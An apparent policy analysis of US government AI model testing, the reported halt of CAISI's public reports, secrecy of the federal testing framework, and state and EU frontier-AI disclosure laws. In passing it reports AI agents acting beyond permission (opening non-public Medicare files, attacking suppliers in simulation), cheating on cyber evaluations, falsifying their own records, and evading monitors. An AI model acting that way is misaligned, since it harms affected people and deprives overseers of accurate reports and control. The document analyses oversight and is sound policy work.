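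The centre's first two public reports on particular models covered American models, and it produced both with UK AISI. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out in November 2024, four weeks after the model. The two institutes had run separate tests and given Anthropic their findings before the release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that only the Americans published their biology results. The report was unfavourable to Anthropic, and a commentary by an advocacy group, Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, found the results on both biology and safeguards alarming. In December, NIST (2024) published a technical report of more than 30 pages on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

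After that, the centre's public reports on particular models covered Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption. The centre later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from China's Moonshot AI, and NIST called it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

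The best example of what these reports contained is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1. The centre ran nine benchmarks in five fields, with American models for comparison. These are three of the results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (the centre's own unpublished test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
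| Advanced science questions (a well-known public test) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

The centre combined the benchmarks by treating models like students sitting an exam. A statistical method estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the models' right and wrong answers. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On the centre's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

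According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but the centre estimated that it was about eight months behind. The centre chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of the tests used questions that weren't public. It also published its settings and computing budgets, and repeated one of DeepSeek's own results to check it was running the model properly. These details let other researchers check much of the work, which matters because readers might suspect an American agency of marking down a Chinese model. The centre also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven tests.

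The evaluation covered only ability and cost. It measured how good GPT-5.5 is at hacking challenges, but not how often the model refuses to help criminals or how easily someone could get around a refusal. The 2024 report on Claude at least covered safeguards.

NIST's list of the centre's publications in early June 2026 includes no report devoted to an American model after o1, although the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. One practical explanation is that anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish what they find, while American developers supply unreleased models under agreements that may promise confidentiality. But the centre had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 too, and it still published both reports. The centre was therefore already publishing very little about American models before the halt in June.

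The centre also published work on methods, such as guidance on the statistics of AI tests and a review of how to monitor AI systems after release. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes lessons from a public contest to attack AI agents, which the centre studied with UK AISI and several developers.

### The halt and what followed

In May 2026 the centre announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down, according to unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 9 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The announcement is missing from NIST's early June list, which fits their account.

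The same report's main claim, also from unnamed people, is that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented President Trump's executive order of June 2. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Neither the White House nor the centre had responded to Gizmodo's questions when it published *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

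The Hindustan Times article suggests a motive besides security. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Meanwhile, OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was urging the administration to preserve the centre's power.

On June 26, US Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported a role for the NSA in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers build on the work. He also pointed to the DeepSeek reports, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

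Within a month, in late July, the centre released an assessment of another Moonshot model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor another Chinese model achieved a full exploit on any of 41 tasks that involved attacking software, while leading American models did so on 20. NIST still listed the assessment in mid-August, and in September the centre published one on Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3.

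In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. The reports had reportedly been halted because officials were still implementing the order, but that reason was becoming less convincing, since the administration had finished its testing framework by then. No new report on an American model seems to have followed.

The reported plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House came in October. CNA, citing The Information, says they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run the centre. Both details come from unnamed officials. If they and the June report are right, an official who told the centre to stop publishing would now supervise the three people moved from it.

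On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said that White House staff had recently asked the centre's officials to report to them informally. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The claim that the centre stopped publishing is too broad, given the reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but it seems right about American models.

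The White House met AI companies again in early December. The commitments described in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) concern the companies' internal teams, auditors and oversight committee. They wouldn't restart the centre's reports.

### Who decides on sharing under the executive order

The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs several departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They are to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who is to consult other officials.

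The Office of Senator Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. The wording doesn't support that very well. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold, the only thing the previous sentence tells officials to determine. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets the director's power as the power to designate covered models. Neither that reading nor the broader one from the Federation of American Scientists includes the power to decide on sharing. That decision belongs to the whole group of departments named at the start of the section, including the Treasury and Homeland Security.

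Budd may still be right in practice. The agency that classifies information usually controls its release, and the NSA will probably write much of the benchmark. The other departments could push to share an assessment with researchers, but they would have trouble releasing it if the NSA objected.

The clause is also narrower than the halt. It covers assessments of cyber capabilities, and doesn't mention tests for biological or chemical weapons, studies of how models behave, or guidance on methods. It provides for sharing with developers and researchers but doesn't mention the public or Congress. It doesn't forbid the centre from publishing unclassified work. Officials could stop the reports on their own authority, but the order didn't require them to.

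### The lawsuit over the framework

Outsiders can't read the rules for testing either. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order makes the benchmarks secret but not the voluntary framework under which developers submit their models. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, said officials weren't going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

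The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and on September 1 it sued four departments and White House offices. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group acted because it believes the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

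In mid-September the group narrowed its request to a few kinds of records, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the documents naming the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month but that the government then declined to produce key documents.

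The government's letter of October 30 included an index of the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. One was the framework, a seven-page Word document dated July 31, and another was a draft executive order from May. The other 28 were messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners for a covered model.

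The government has a decent case for withholding the 28 messages. It says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists, which the law protects as commercial secrets. Disclosing which organisations hold a powerful hacking model would also show thieves where they could steal it.

The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The government claims that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", which is close to the official test for top secret material. Yet officials discussed the document with staff from several AI companies in August, and the spokesperson's remark implied that at least some of the material was unclassified. The government also relies on a law about sharing cybersecurity information and on an exemption for internal advice and presidential communications. The exemption for advice mainly protects discussion before a decision and doesn't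 usually cover the policy that officials adopt. The protection for presidential communications is broader, but in 2013 a federal judge refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely among agencies.

Courts rarely question officials' judgment about whether a document should be classified, so Protect Democracy could easily lose on the passages that describe secret tests. It has a better chance of getting the ordinary rules, such as how a developer applies or what happens when a review runs late. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by early November.

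### Which findings need secrecy

The administration has some good reasons for caution. A detailed report on what a model can attack helps hostile states choose which model to steal or copy. The NSA's secret questions probably also reveal what American hackers know how to do. Even a result that looks harmless may be useful to an adversary who combines it with dozens of others.

If the centre's testers are closer to the White House and the people who make the big decisions about frontier models, their findings may also count for more than they did in 2026, even if the public reads fewer of them. A private warning does more good than a public report if it delays a dangerous release and everyone in government would have ignored the report.

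These reasons apply to some kinds of finding much more than to others:

| Finding | Who could misuse it | What the centre could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and scores from the NSA's benchmark | Hostile states | The fact of the test, and whether the developer made changes |
| A flaw that nobody has fixed | Anyone able to exploit it | Its existence at once, and details after a fix |
| How often attackers get past a model's safeguards | Attackers, if they learn the method | The rate, without the method |
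| Scores on tests that outsiders can run | Almost nobody, since the scores are easy to get | Full results |
| Guidance and statistical methods | Almost nobody | Everything |

The centre's record makes a blanket ban hard to defend. It published GPT-5.5's score on hacking challenges in May 2026, and the July report on Kimi K3 compared Chinese models with leading American ones. If American models' cyber scores are too sensitive to publish, neither should have come out. The centre seems able to report how capable American models are when the comparison makes a Chinese model look weak, but it no longer reports separately on American models' failings. That pattern is easier to explain by politics or confidentiality agreements than by national security.

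Critics worry that if findings stay secret, customers can compare only the companies' own figures, not results from a single tester. A secret report is also easy to soften. If an official asked for a gentler summary of a favoured company's model, readers of a published report might notice that the conclusion didn't match the numbers. Tests of risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights rarely need secret information. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows those risks.

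The government can keep a report from the public and still share it with Congress. Members of Congress can see classified material without applying for a clearance, and many of their staff have clearances. The centre could send a full report to the relevant committees and publish a short version. TechRadar nevertheless describes Congress as uninformed about the framework. It is hard to think of a security reason for that, since officials discussed the same document with company staff.

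### Britain, crash tests and weapons tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes the kind of finding that American officials want to withhold. Its 2026 posts include evaluations of the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a September report that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacks software suppliers without permission. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. That month it also reported that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

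The UK AI Security Institute also reports its own mistakes. After models took unauthorised actions against real people during its tests, it published an account covering 122 runs of seven models. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

Britain publishes similar results, so the American government protects very little by keeping its own secret. The comparison has limits, though. UK AISI tests models on simulated networks that it designs, which may reveal less than a benchmark based on the NSA's knowledge. It may also hold back its worst findings, as it seems to have done in 2024, when only the Americans published biology results. It also depends on American companies for access, so it has reasons to be tactful.

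A government can rate products without the makers' permission, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does with cars. The agency buys cars from dealers, crashes them according to a published procedure, and gives them star ratings that buyers can compare. A carmaker can dispute a result but can't stop its publication. Crash ratings don't help anyone attack a car, but an AI model's hacking score may help a criminal choose which model to use.

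The centre could also test models already on sale. It could pay for ordinary access, without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publish how often each model gave dangerous help or took actions its user hadn't approved. The tests would reveal little about what the models could do without their safeguards, but they would cover the versions the public uses.

Weapons tests are the harder comparison, because publishing a weapon's weaknesses can help an enemy. The law requires the Pentagon's independent testing office to put its annual reports online. In 2026 the office took down all its public reports, including some that had been available for years, and now only people with a Defense Department access card can read them. The official reason, according to Military Times, is that adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

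That reason deserves some weight. An analyst once needed months to read decades of test reports and find weaknesses that had never been fixed, and a model might do it in an afternoon. But foreign governments had years to copy the old reports, so removing them now mainly inconveniences Americans. The timing also looks bad, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by late August.

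Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how the Bradley Fighting Vehicle had performed in tests. Generals who wanted the vehicle had a motive to hide poor results, and officials who want American AI to win a race have a similar one. The security argument is also weaker for AI than for weapons in one respect, because a developer can often change a filter within days, while the Army may need years to strengthen a vehicle's armour. Once the filter has changed, the old test result is far less useful to an attacker.

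The Pentagon case also shows that a duty to publish is not enough on its own. The weapons office had that duty, and its reports still disappeared. But the duty did let Warren and Norcross point to a specific rule that had been broken. Members of Congress who ask about the AI centre's reports have no comparable rule to cite.

### What a company may publish about its own model

If the centre won't publish a result, the developer sometimes can. In September 2025, after fixing the two flaws the centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI disclosed them. Nothing suggests that either finding was classified.

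If officials test a model with classified questions, the score and any description of the questions are normally classified too. Employees with clearances sign a lifelong promise not to disclose what they learn, and they can lose their clearances or face prosecution if they break it. The company would need the government's permission to publish the result, even though the model is its own.

The government has much less power over what a company discovers for itself. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It also forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. A test that a company ran on its own computers, with questions its chemists wrote, doesn't become classified because the NSA later ran a similar one.

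Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret as soon as anyone writes it down, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A developer that tests its model on nuclear weapon design could therefore produce legally secret text by accident. No similar law covers biology or hacking.

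A few other laws can restrict private research. If a company files a patent application, the government can order it kept secret. Export rules can limit who receives technical information, but they generally exempt unclassified information that anyone may read. The First Amendment would also make it very hard for officials to get a court order barring a company from publishing its own safety research. In 1971, the Nixon administration failed to win a ban on publishing the Pentagon Papers, even though those documents were classified.

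A company can also give up some of this freedom by contract. The June order, published in the Federal Register, makes the government's access to a model "subject to" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Read plainly, these requirements protect the developer's secrets from officials and don't restrict what the developer can say. But the terms are in the seven-page framework, which only the participants have seen. Before signing, a developer should check whether the terms would restrict what it can publish about its own tests. It should also write up and date its own results before a classified test begins, because otherwise it may have trouble showing later which findings were its own.

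The law also allows companies to publish reports that are truthful but misleading. Suppose a developer's own test suggests that its model gives little help with chemical weapons, but a classified test finds that it gives a lot. The law lets the company publish the first result but forbids it to mention the second. Readers would wrongly conclude that the model gives little help, and employees who knew about the classified result couldn't correct them.

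Intelligence agencies have a partial remedy, known as a tearline. They write a less sensitive version of a secret report below a marked line, so they can pass it to people who aren't allowed to see the rest. The centre could do the same for each classified test of a model and publish the less sensitive version when the developer releases the model. The centre could leave out the score and still confirm which kinds of danger it had tested for, whether the developer had fixed the serious problems, and whether anything in the developer's public report conflicted with the government's findings.

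## Reports the law requires, and what may be kept out of them

Developers can refuse most requests for safety information, but a few laws now require some disclosure. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each require developers of the most advanced models to document how they manage catastrophic risks, describe their new models, and report serious incidents to an authority. None of these laws requires a company to publish its safety research as such. A company has to publish an alarming experiment only if it belongs in one of the required documents.

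### The four laws compared

The three state laws are similar. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York replaced the original text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies long passages of SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on the same template.

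The EU's 2024 AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models fairly briefly, and most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

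| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Definitions close to California's | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; heavier duties generally above 10^25 operations |
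| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What they send to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documents on request |
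| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; yearly outside audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026; older models from August 2, 2027 |

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines and the audit date. The audits check whether a company follows its own framework and makes the legally required disclosures, not whether its models are safe.

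In California, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for such companies, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold for the penalty. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

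California and New York set these penalties only for large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report serious incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

### A summary for the public and a file for the authority

Under all four laws, the public gets a summary and an authority gets more sensitive material in confidence. In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code writes a full report on each of its riskiest models and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally by the day of release. Any public version is a shortened copy of that report, so the AI Office can check whether the two are consistent.

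California's confidential reports mostly cover the risks from models that a company uses internally, such as a model getting round the systems that monitor it. They aren't fuller versions of the public reports. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to any other schedule. Both states receive summaries, so their officials don't routinely see the test results behind a system card.

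SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, even if the public can't have it. Giving a model like Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners who use it to find software flaws would therefore seem to require a public report, but giving it to METR or a government tester mainly for evaluation wouldn't. A research model that never leaves the company needs no public report, however dangerous it is.

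A large developer might find that its unreleased model recognises risky chemistry questions and answers them anyway. If its staff found this during a catastrophic risk assessment under the company's framework, SB 53 requires the company to summarise the assessment and its results when it releases the model. If a different team found it in a side project, the law probably doesn't require the company to tell anyone. The company writes the framework, so it largely decides which findings it has to report.

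The laws also differ in what authorities may pass on. California's Attorney General and emergency office may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't list the summaries about internal use among the documents they may send. New York's office may send both incident reports and those summaries to other government bodies, and has more discretion over how much weight to give trade secrets. European officials must protect confidential information but may share it with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it adequately.

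### Redactions and public-records requests

SB 53 lets a company remove material from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company has to describe what kind of material it removed and explain why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It also has to keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's rule is substantially the same. Under the EU Code, the public summary can omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard, but the AI Office gets the unredacted report unless national security law prevents it.

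Anthropic voluntarily marked the redactions in its sabotage report and let METR judge whether they were justified. SB 53 does not assign anyone to make that judgment. The Attorney General could presumably demand the unredacted text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to doubt the published version.

Two other provisions affect companies that work with federal testers. The right to redact to comply with federal law would cover classified results. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agreement with strict enough confidentiality terms might therefore override a duty to publish under California law, at least if the agreement is a contract and not just a memorandum of understanding.

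SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published a reassuring test of its own but withheld a bad classified result could argue that federal law barred it from disclosing that result. Its defence would be weaker if it had also announced that the model was safe.

California exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from public-records requests because releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. New York exempts incident reports too. S. 8828 is also meant to exempt assessments of internal use, but it cites section 1421, and the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat that as a drafting error, though someone who wants the assessments could argue that they aren't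 exempt.

These exemptions don't bind the federal government. If California sends a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act applies to the agency's copy, and the company has to rely on that law's exemptions for trade secrets.

The public instead gets an annual report with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. So few companies train models this large that anonymity will be hard to achieve. If officials describe a single incident in enough detail to be useful, readers may well guess whose model was involved, but without those details they may learn only that something happened.

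### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10. Probably none of these laws required a report, though this seems like the sort of event a reporting law should cover.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury. Another is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for events that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. As far as is publicly known, opening these files caused none of these harms.

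The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent can open files it shouldn't without deceiving anyone, so the case for a report would be stronger if OpenAI's logs showed that the agent had hidden its actions from the company's monitors. New York's law uses the same four definitions but wasn't yet in force.

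It is harder to say whether EU rules would require a report. The AI Act covers serious incidents such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. An incident involving files on one portal might not be serious enough, and EU law might not apply to an Australian health scheme. The answer would also depend on whether the agent ran on a model that OpenAI offered in Europe.

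Had the definitions been met, the deadlines would have depended on the day in August when OpenAI found out:

| Rule | Due date if OpenAI learned on August 1 | Due date if OpenAI learned on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | August 4 | September 3 |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 6 | September 5 |
| California, 15 days | August 16 | September 15 |

A report on September 10 would have missed New York's deadline and the EU's five-day deadline no matter when OpenAI learned of the incident. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after August 26. These dates are simplified because New York's deadline runs from when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and a company can argue about when that was.

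The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so none of them would have required a report in the weeks between June and August, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. A company with poor monitoring therefore has fewer duties to report than one that watches its agents closely.

The report would also have gone to California rather than to Australia. California's ordinary incident reports go to the state's emergency office, which may inform the federal government but has no stated power to inform a foreign one. SB 53 doesn't generally require a developer to tell the victim. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the personal information, which can't do much until it knows about the breach.

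The definitions are narrow because, if every unexpected action by an agent counted, developers would send thousands of reports and officials would miss the important ones. But an authority that hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses will learn very little from mistakes that do little harm. American aviation rules require airlines to report some failures even when nobody is hurt, such as a malfunction of the flight controls. A sensible equivalent for AI would cover any case in which an agent enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage.

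### What has happened so far

Around the time SB 53 took effect, large developers published the frameworks it requires them to make public. Anthropic's, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so companies have a reason to put their firm promises in the legal document and their ambitious ones elsewhere. This makes the legal documents less demanding, though it may also make them more honest.

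The first public dispute was over this rule. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards against misbehaviour that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The Attorney General doesn't seem to have brought a public case over this or any other alleged violation of SB 53.

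An outsider could make this complaint only because the framework was public, which is the best evidence so far that the publication duty is useful. The complaint also shows why a framework's wording matters, since a company will seldom clearly break one that is vague enough.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is more likely to count as a critical safety incident than the Medicare files, because some agents tried to falsify their own records. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't count because the attack happened during a test or didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did have to report it, California's 15-day deadline would have passed in early August. Outsiders can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report, because the report would be exempt from disclosure.

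In Europe, the Commission has been able to back its information requests with fines since August 2, 2026. A request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company just for giving incorrect or misleading answers. It can then demand access to the model and, if it finds a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. NIST has none of these powers. No fine against a developer of a general-purpose model appears to be public yet. An information request isn't an accusation, and a regulator in its first months would probably issue far more requests than fines.

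### Staff who report concerns

Employees may know about an incident that a company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on what it has done. It must share the reports with its directors every quarter, but withhold a report from any director accused in it.

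The protection is strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

But few people qualify, because the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its definition doesn't mention contractors or former staff. An engineer on a product team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality and may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

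SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist, an outside researcher or an evaluator such as METR. This part of the law would probably have done little for the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, even if everything they say is true, because the dispute was about conversations with an outside researcher. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, are broader. They include contractors and former workers, and protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

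New York's act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law protects people who report substantial dangers to public safety. The Illinois law has such a section, which gives employees confidential channels for raising safety concerns and protects those who use them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Companies can also use contracts to keep staff quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. SB 53 now forbids developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a danger to the authorities. It doesn't ban non-disparagement agreements in general, so a company may still be able to pay someone to stay silent in public, as long as that person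 can talk to the Attorney General. Ordinary confidentiality agreements have a legitimate purpose, since staff know how to build the models, but it is much harder to think of a safety reason for a promise not to criticise.

Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is still mostly a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it doesn't seem to have become law. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports to federal agencies and Congress, and prevent companies from making people sign these rights away.

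The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes its requirements for independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases says the bill would also require companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A federal law of this kind would reach every American developer, but employees would still need protection when a company leaves something out of its reports.

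### Objections to the reporting laws

Critics worry that the reports will be formulaic, and parts of them certainly will be. SB 53's transparency report has to contain the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Anyone could find most of that on a product page. Large developers also have to summarize their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. The law sets no minimum level of detail for these summaries, so a company could comply with two bland paragraphs.

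Even so, a legal duty affects when a company publishes its report. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model was above the computing threshold, Google's late model card would have been a violation, because the law requires companies to publish the report before or with the model. New York's law may also lead to more substantive disclosures, because it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, a phrase missing from California's law, and lets the new office write further rules.

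Another complaint is that companies face a different law in every state. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) see an "emerging patchwork". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, however, finds signs of consensus because the state laws share core priorities with international approaches.

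For paperwork, the second view seems more accurate. A company can write one framework and one incident report that satisfy the strictest state, then send the report to several offices, which is more a nuisance than a conflict. California and New York also allow a company to follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead, once there is one that the state accepts as equally strict. The objection becomes more serious when states require different tests or audits, because a company can't reuse one state's results in another.

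Cost is a weak objection to the reports themselves. A company with $500 million in revenue that trains frontier models can afford to pay someone to summarise its own risk assessments. Outside audits cost more, and New York will also charge large developers for running its office. Experts may be scarcer than money, as they are already busy with voluntary reviews.

The risk of leaks deserves more attention, because a state emergency office may hold descriptions of how several companies' models escaped their controls, which would interest criminals and foreign spies. California therefore limits access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Martinez (2025) notes that SB 53's right to redact applies only to published documents, while developers often hold other firms' information under nondisclosure agreements. A company could therefore breach such an agreement by giving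 the state a complete report.

That conflict should be rare. The confidential documents are summaries, and an incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Commercial contracts also commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. Keeping these documents short limits the damage from a leak, but it also limits what officials can learn. If they need transcripts or a full technical analysis, it would be safer to read them on the company's systems than to store copies in a state office.

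### Massachusetts and public test results

Massachusetts has considered going much further by making outside testers' findings public. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, the first version of the Senate's bill required safety frameworks and let the Attorney General sue developers, but it only set up a commission to consider whether developers should have to hire outside auditors. The version that the Senate passed on July 23, 2026 required outside reviews rather than leaving the question to a commission.

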